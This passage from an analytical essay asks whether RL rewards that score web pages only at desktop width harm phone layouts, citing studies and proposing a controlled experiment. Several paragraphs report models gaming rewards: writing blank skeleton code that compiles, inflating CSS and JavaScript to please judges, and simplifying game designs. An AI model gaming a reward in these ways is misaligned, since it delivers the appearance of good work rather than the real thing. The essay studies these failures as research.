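These results need some caution. The people who ran the comparison also built the winning system. The study describes all its Claude Code results as new runs, but every published figure for Claude Code with Gemini 3 Flash matches the one in Vision2Web, so that row should not count as independent confirmation. The models are also behind the strongest ones available in late 2026.

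### Why the studies disagree about rankings

The task is probably one reason. WebCompat's prompt did not mention phones, so the results depended on what each generator does by default. Vision2Web requested a phone layout, so every model had to attempt one. Even GPT-5.1, in Claude Code with phone designs supplied, scored 40.6 on phones and 47.5 on desktop.

The rendering method may also matter. If the Vision2Web evaluator resizes a desktop browser to phone width, a missing viewport meta tag won't lower a model's score.

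Whether the ranking changes also depends on what the tester compares. The ranking stayed the same when He et al. compared models within one agent, but it changed in the October study, which compared tools that used the same model, perhaps because the tools use the phone designs differently. A desktop score is therefore most likely to mislead when the request doesn't mention phones or when the systems work in very different ways.

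### When a desktop reward is indifferent to phones

The claim about training is harder to test. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many pages, a program or judge gives each one a score called a reward, and training makes the model more likely to write pages like the high-scoring ones. In GRPO, a popular method, the model writes several pages for the same request, and training depends on how far each page's reward is above or below the group's average.

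Suppose one page in the group is the responsive example page and another is its fixed-column version. Both get the same reward at 1,440 pixels, so training favours neither. Because the reward doesn't measure layout at phone widths, the model's phone layouts may stay as they were or change for unrelated reasons.

A desktop reward can also penalise responsive work. Suppose the task is to copy a desktop picture with three cards that are 376, 384 and 392 pixels wide. Fixed widths reproduce them exactly. Three equal fluid columns make every card 384 pixels wide, so the second and third cards start 8 pixels too far right and their text no longer lines up with the picture.

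In *WebCoder*, Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a reward of this kind to train a web-development agent. For copying tasks, 60 per cent of the reward came from a pixel-level comparison with the reference and 40 per cent from a vision-language model. If the 8-pixel shift lowers the pixel score by 0.02, the responsive page's total reward falls by 0.012. That is about 0.15 standard deviations, since rewards for the same task had a standard deviation of 0.078. This would push the agent only weakly towards fixed widths, but in the same direction every time the situation arose.

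Scoring at one width need not favour desktop-only pages, because a responsive page can also match the picture exactly. Its columns could have the fluid widths `376fr 384fr 392fr`, and a media query could stack them on a phone. The reward penalises only the simplest responsive code. Without a reference picture, this penalty disappears because there is no exact width to match.

A time penalty may also favor desktop-only pages. Dou and colleagues subtract 0.1 from the reward when an agent uses up its time. Writing and checking phone styles takes time but doesn't raise a score measured at desktop width, so an agent that skips this work is less likely to be penalized.

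### Which widths the training rewards use

The training tasks that Dou and colleagues publish ask for a page at a desktop width of 1,440 pixels. One of them, a landing page for an invented product called FlowTide, also asks for no horizontal overflow on narrow screens. But the vision-language judge receives a single screenshot and is instructed not to speculate about anything outside it. The other part of the reward checks that the required sections are present. A FlowTide page that overflows on a phone can therefore get the same reward as one that doesn't.

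After training, they tested the agent on Vision2Web's interactive sites, where its visual score rose from 36.4 to 57.7. They did not report results for the static pages, which have separate phone and tablet scores, or for any other test at phone width, so it is unclear whether the agent's phone layouts got better or worse.

*BoT-GRPO*, also from October 2026, renders each page at 1,280 by 800 pixels. For web pages, it reports how many compile and how often a vision-language model prefers their renderings to those of pages from other training methods. Neither result measures how a page adapts to a phone.

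Dou and colleagues tested the effect of removing parts of their system for handling long tasks, and *BoT-GRPO* compared training methods and combinations of rewards. Neither study compared a model trained on desktop renderings with one trained on several widths, so they provide no controlled evidence that desktop rewards produce more desktop-only pages.

### What happens when a reward leaves something out

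There is better evidence that training can harm qualities the reward leaves out. When *BoT-GRPO* rewarded pages only for compiling and passing automatic code checks, the compile rate rose to about 74 per cent, but the model learned to write skeleton code that compiled but showed a blank page. Adding a judge that rated usefulness and appearance by reading the code restored the gains in quality.

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports a similar problem with judges that saw only code and fixed screenshots. Models trained with these judges wrote longer and longer CSS and JavaScript to raise their scores. With a judge that operated each page in a browser, code length stayed stable and test scores were higher.

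Leaving appearance out of the reward can also do harm. In *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model mainly on small browser games and rewarded it for how well the games worked when an agent played them. The games worked better but looked worse, because the model could raise its reward by simplifying the design. The researchers then compared each game with a screenshot of a well-designed reference and subtracted points if the game looked clearly worse, which reduced the decline in appearance.

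These cases make the claim about phone layouts plausible, but they don't show how large the effect would be. In each case, the model could raise its reward by sacrificing a quality that the reward ignored. Sacrificing the phone layout often gains the model nothing, because one page can look excellent at both widths. The damage should therefore be greatest where responsive code lowers the desktop score, as in the pixel-matching example.

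### Choosing pages by their desktop scores

Developers also use scores to choose among finished pages. The Qwen Team, for example, had a model write four pages for each request, then used its browser-based judge to select pages for further training.

Suppose 40 per cent of a model's pages fail on phones, and these failures are unrelated to desktop score. If a developer generates four pages and picks the one with the highest desktop score, it will still fail on phones 40 per cent of the time. Selecting by desktop score doesn't make phone layouts worse, but the developer often misses a page that works, because at least one of the four works on phones 97 per cent of the time (1 − 0.4⁴ = 0.974).

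Scoring only at desktop width would raise the failure rate only if a model's better-looking desktop pages were also more likely to fail on phones. WebCompat's averages don't show whether they are. The generator with the highest judged quality has a failure rate of 42 per cent, well below the overall 68 per cent. The top four generators by judged quality have 92 failures in 122 pages (75 per cent), compared with 47 in 81 (58 per cent) for the bottom four, but GPT-5.1's 43 pages account for the difference.

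Comparing pages from the same generator would be more informative. Guo and colleagues have released their dataset, so a researcher could score the desktop renderings and check whether each generator's highest-scoring pages fail more often. This would need no new training.

### An experiment that could settle the training claim

To test the effect of the training width, a researcher could start three copies of a model from the same point and treat them differently:

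| Copy | Renderings used for the reward | Judgments per page |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | none | none |
| Desktop-trained | 1,440 pixels | three, averaged |
| Trained on three widths | 390 (in phone emulation), 768 and 1,440 pixels | one at each width, averaged |

The two trained copies should get the same requests and the same number of training steps. Both should also get three judgments per page, so that the desktop-trained copy doesn't do worse merely because it had less feedback. The researcher should repeat the training several times, because the results of a single run can vary by chance.

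Half the requests should mention phones. Some should come with a desktop picture to copy and others with only a description. If models use fixed widths because of pixel matching, fixed-width pages should appear mostly in the tasks with pictures.

The final test needs new requests and some widths that neither copy was trained on, such as 360, 600 and 820 pixels. It should use browser measurements and human raters who don't know which copy wrote each page. The judge used in training could reward a page for exploiting that judge's weaknesses.

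If the desktop-trained copy does worse on phones than the copy trained on three widths, the extra widths helped. Showing that desktop training causes desktop-only pages also requires the desktop-trained copy to do worse on phones than the untrained copy.

Even then, counting desktop-only pages can mislead. Suppose 60 of the untrained copy's 100 pages work on a desktop, and half of those fail on phones. After desktop training, 90 work on a desktop, and half of those still fail on phones. Desktop-only pages have risen from 30 to 45, but so have pages that work on both. The useful figure is the share of working desktop pages that fail on phones, which has stayed at 50 per cent.

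The researcher would need about 390 working desktop pages from each copy to detect a rise in this share from 40 to 50 per cent, and more if many of the pages answer the same requests. With only the 203 pages that WebCompat analysed, the researcher could easily miss a difference of that size.

### Desktop tools and unprompted responsive code

One reply to the objection is that some pages are desktop tools. The test requests in *BoT-GRPO* include dashboards and data visualisations as well as forms. If office staff will use a dashboard only on large monitors, a poor phone layout does them no harm, and a phone score would penalise the page for missing a requirement nobody set. But many people will fill in a sign-up form on a phone. Anyone building a benchmark that contains both should decide which requests to exempt from phone scoring before seeing the results. Even a desktop tool needs more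 than one test width, since people zoom in and put windows side by side.

Another reply is that models often write responsive code without being asked. In WebCompat, 64 of the 203 pages had no failures in any environment, although the prompt never mentioned phones. For v0, the figure was 14 of 19. A desktop score does not mark down a page that already works everywhere, so training on it may leave the habit of writing responsive code intact. Some training methods also protect existing habits by penalising a model for moving too far from its starting point. Wang and colleagues include such a penalty, but Dou and colleagues' published training objective does not.

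The starting files can also help. Dou and colleagues give their agent a project that already contains the main HTML file. In projects of this type, that file normally includes the viewport meta tag, so the agent doesn't have to add it, although it can still write columns that are too wide for a phone. A model that writes the whole page has to add the tag itself and may leave it out.
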